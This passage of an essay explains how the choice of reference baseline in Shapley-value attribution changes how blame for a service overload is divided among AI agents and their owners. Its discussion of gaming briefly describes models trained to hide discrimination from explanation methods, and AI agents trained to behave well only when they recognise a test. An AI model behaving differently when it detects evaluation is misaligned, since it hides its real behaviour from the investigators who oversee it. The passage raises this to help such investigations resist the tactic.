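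The reference must be possible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models that predict physical quantities across space, recommends against using zero as the reference for properties that can't be zero, such as density. The reference should also be relevant. Merrick and Taly consider a program that grades a student's work B+, and suggest comparing that work with work that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with everything submitted. Finally, the argument for a reference should make sense to someone who doesn't know whom the reference favors.

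### One prediction, several baselines

Researchers who explain model predictions face the same choice, and call the reference a baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent inputs: drawing them at random, drawing them to fit the inputs that are present, or generating them by following the causal links in the data. The third resembles letting the other contributors respond when one of them is switched.

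Merrick and Taly give a case in which the baseline changes the sign of a share. Their model predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and it gave a surprisingly low score to a well-educated person. They compared this person with others in the data, one at a time, and sorted the comparisons into five groups, each containing comparisons with similar shares. The table gives the average shares of three of the model's five inputs.

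| Group | Proportion of comparisons | Average score of the people compared | Education | Capital gain | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

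Education's average share is only −0.01, but its effect depends on the reference group. It raised the score by 0.08 compared with the people in group 4 and lowered it by 0.47 compared with those in group 5. Marital status has a negative share in every group, so we can say it lowered the score whichever group we choose. Merrick and Taly formed the groups by sorting the shares, which makes the contrasts between groups as sharp as possible. The reversal for education is still real, since it appears in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

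They also tried baselines that made every possible value of an input equally likely. Capital gain then had a share of −0.79, far larger in magnitude than any other input's. The person had no capital gain, and neither did over 90 percent of the people in the data, but nearly all the invented people had some. An investigator who makes up reference behavior without checking what contributors really do could make the same mistake.

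Measuring the quality of an explanation doesn't settle which baseline to use. *OperatorSHAP* compares a baseline of zero with one set at the average. Both scored similarly on its faithfulness test, which checks whether the shares reflect what the model does. But the two sets of shares differed greatly for one prediction about flow through a porous material. Both sets can be accurate, since each describes a comparison with a different baseline.

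Some variation comes only from sampling, as with the bicycle rentals. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs of SHAP, a popular program for calculating these shares, can produce different explanations for the same prediction if they use different background samples. Anyone who draws references at random should therefore keep the sample with the results so that others can repeat the calculation.

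### What an average over references means

Averaging over several references to avoid choosing one still requires someone to choose the weights. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), for example, prefers to compare a prediction with the model's average output because a single chosen baseline "can be arbitrary".

If the four references for the overloaded service get equal weight, the shares are 15.42 for A, 12.92 for B and −3.33 for C, with 5 units of residual harm. If someone then counts usual load over the past week and usual load over the past year as separate references, although they give the same figures, there are five references and the shares become 12.33, 16.33 and −2.67. B now bears more than A, though nobody has learned anything new about the overload.

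The weights have a clear meaning when they are probabilities for a disputed fact. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that A and B had quotas of 30 and 50, and 30 percent likely that the quotas were 50 and 30. The shares are 30 and 0 in the first case and 10 and 20 in the second, so the expected shares are 24 and 6. This is a reasonable way to settle a bill when nobody can recover the original agreement. It is a worse basis for discipline, because B probably broke no rule. A exceeded its quota in either case, and a disciplinary panel could rely on that instead of the average.

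The weights can also be frequencies, as with past behavior. If they instead express how much the parties respect two competing standards, the average is a compromise. Owners who can't agree whether to use habit or quotas might accept 15 each for A and B, the average of those two references. That may be a good settlement, but it looks like a finding that both agents were moderately at fault, although each reference blames only one of them.

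### Different references for different contributors

Contributors don't all need the same kind of reference. We could judge A against its quota and B against its usual load. But if each owner may choose, A's owner will pick its usual load of 60, B's owner will pick its quota of 50, and C's owner can pick either, since both are 20. Every agent then matches its reference, so nobody is to blame and the whole overload of 30 is residual. There is an argument for each choice, but the three reference loads together would overload the service by the same amount.

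Opponents can also mix references, using a different one for each party. Using absence for A, the quota for B and the substitute for C gives shares of 40, 0 and −10, so A bears more than the whole harm. Using habit for A, the quota for B and absence for C gives C a share of 20 and the others nothing. So if mixing is unrestricted, even the finding that C never bears more than A or B no longer holds.

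The symmetry axiom doesn't guarantee equal shares for two agents that behaved identically. In Sundararajan and Najmi's version, two inputs that the model treats identically must receive equal shares if they have the same actual value and the same baseline. If the two agents are given different references, their shares can therefore differ without breaking any axiom.

An investigator can fairly use different references for different contributors if their positions differ and the same rule is applied to everyone. The rule might be to use a contributor's written duty if it had one, and otherwise what a competent person would have done. An AI agent could then be compared with its quota, and its human supervisor with what a competent supervisor would have done. The investigator can check for favoritism by imagining that two contributors had swapped roles. If their references would not swap too,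 the difference does not come from their roles and needs another justification.

The investigator should also calculate H(r) for the mixture, because references that are each safe within their own set, such as the usual loads and the quotas, may be unsafe when combined.

### Choosing the reference after the event

Once the loads are logged, each party can work out which reference suits it. A's owner prefers usual load, under which A owes nothing. B's owner prefers the quotas, and C's owner prefers the substitute, which gives C a credit of 20. The operator prefers any other reference to the substitute, which leaves 20 units of harm assigned to nobody. Each party can defend its choice with a respectable principle while accepting all the measurements.

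Readers may not notice how the choice of reference has affected a verdict. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they treat absent inputs, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. But the odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear ranged across versions from 0.57 to 1.52 times the average. Three versions also raised the odds of greater confidence by roughly half, compared with no explanation. The reviewers were assessing risk, not dividing blame, but the results suggest that a party who picks the reference may also influence how convincing the report seems.

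Fixing the reference before the event removes much of this freedom. The owners don't yet know which agent will cause the next overload, so they have less reason to favor a particular rule (though the owner of a heavy user can make a good guess). Owners also know in advance what load to stay within. If A's reference will be its quota of 30 units, A's owner can expect to pay for any load above that whenever the service overloads, and so has a reason to limit A's use. An owner who expects to persuade others afterwards to use the agent's habitual load as the reference doesn't have that reason.

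A contract works well when the parties know one another, as they do at the service. It could set each agent's reference at its quota for the day, or its actual load if that was lower, and use the stock program's 40 units for an agent without a quota. It should also specify whether other agents' loads stay as logged, who bears residual harm, and whether negative shares earn a payment. Strangers on a road have no contract, so an industry standard or a traffic rule has to set these terms. A company that runs all the agents can put them in its incident rules.

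People can fairly be held to a fixed reference only if they had a chance to know and follow it. George and colleagues assume that all agents know their prescribed moves, but note that this assumption may fail when self-driving cars share the road with people. Human drivers may not know the "proper response" a safety standard prescribes, or may be unable to carry it out. An agreement between two car companies also can't bind an injured pedestrian who never saw it.

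Announcing the reference in advance also has the drawback of making it easier to game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on two popular explanation methods that test a model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the unrealistic ones, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The owner of an AI agent could similarly train it to behave well only during tests if investigators always rerun it in an artificial situation that it can recognise. The reference situations should therefore resemble real operation, and investigators can keep the specific test cases secret while publishing the rule for choosing them.

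A fixed reference may also become unsuitable, for example when a hardware fault reduces the service's capacity. The parties can then amend it, but the amendment should apply only to later incidents. If nobody fixed a reference beforehand, someone who hasn't seen the agents' loads can still choose one before anyone calculates the shares.

### Is the verdict arbitrary?

If A owes 30 or nothing depending on someone's choice of reference, a critic could call the verdict arbitrary and say the calculation merely hides that choice. The same complaint arises when a model's prediction is divided among its inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that, for the same model and input, switching the baseline from zero to the average can reverse the sign of most inputs' shares. They argue that this is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they claim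 their result is the only correct one. Otherwise the shares should change, because changing the baseline changes the question.

That is a good defense of the arithmetic, but a contributor who gets the bill can still ask why it should depend on this comparison. The answer has to give a reason for using this comparison to set the bill. The choice isn't arbitrary merely because others were possible. If the parties agreed to the quotas to decide who may send how much, they have a reason to use them for compensation, and B's owner can point to it.

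Sometimes there is no good reason to choose one reference over another. The engineer who wants to redesign the agents had two sensible references, which gave A and B shares from 0 to 30. It would be arbitrary to pick one of them and announce that B is responsible for everything. The engineer can still report that C needs no change, and then test changes to both A and B.

Other disagreements have little to do with the reference. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey advise that before concluding that two methods really disagree, analysts should confirm that both explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then compare their baselines and their treatment of absent inputs, and then measure the sampling error.

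Two investigators who divide the same harm differently should compare their harm functions, lists of contributors, references, and assumptions about how other contributors respond. If all of these match and both investigators calculated exact Shapley values, at least one of them has made a mistake.
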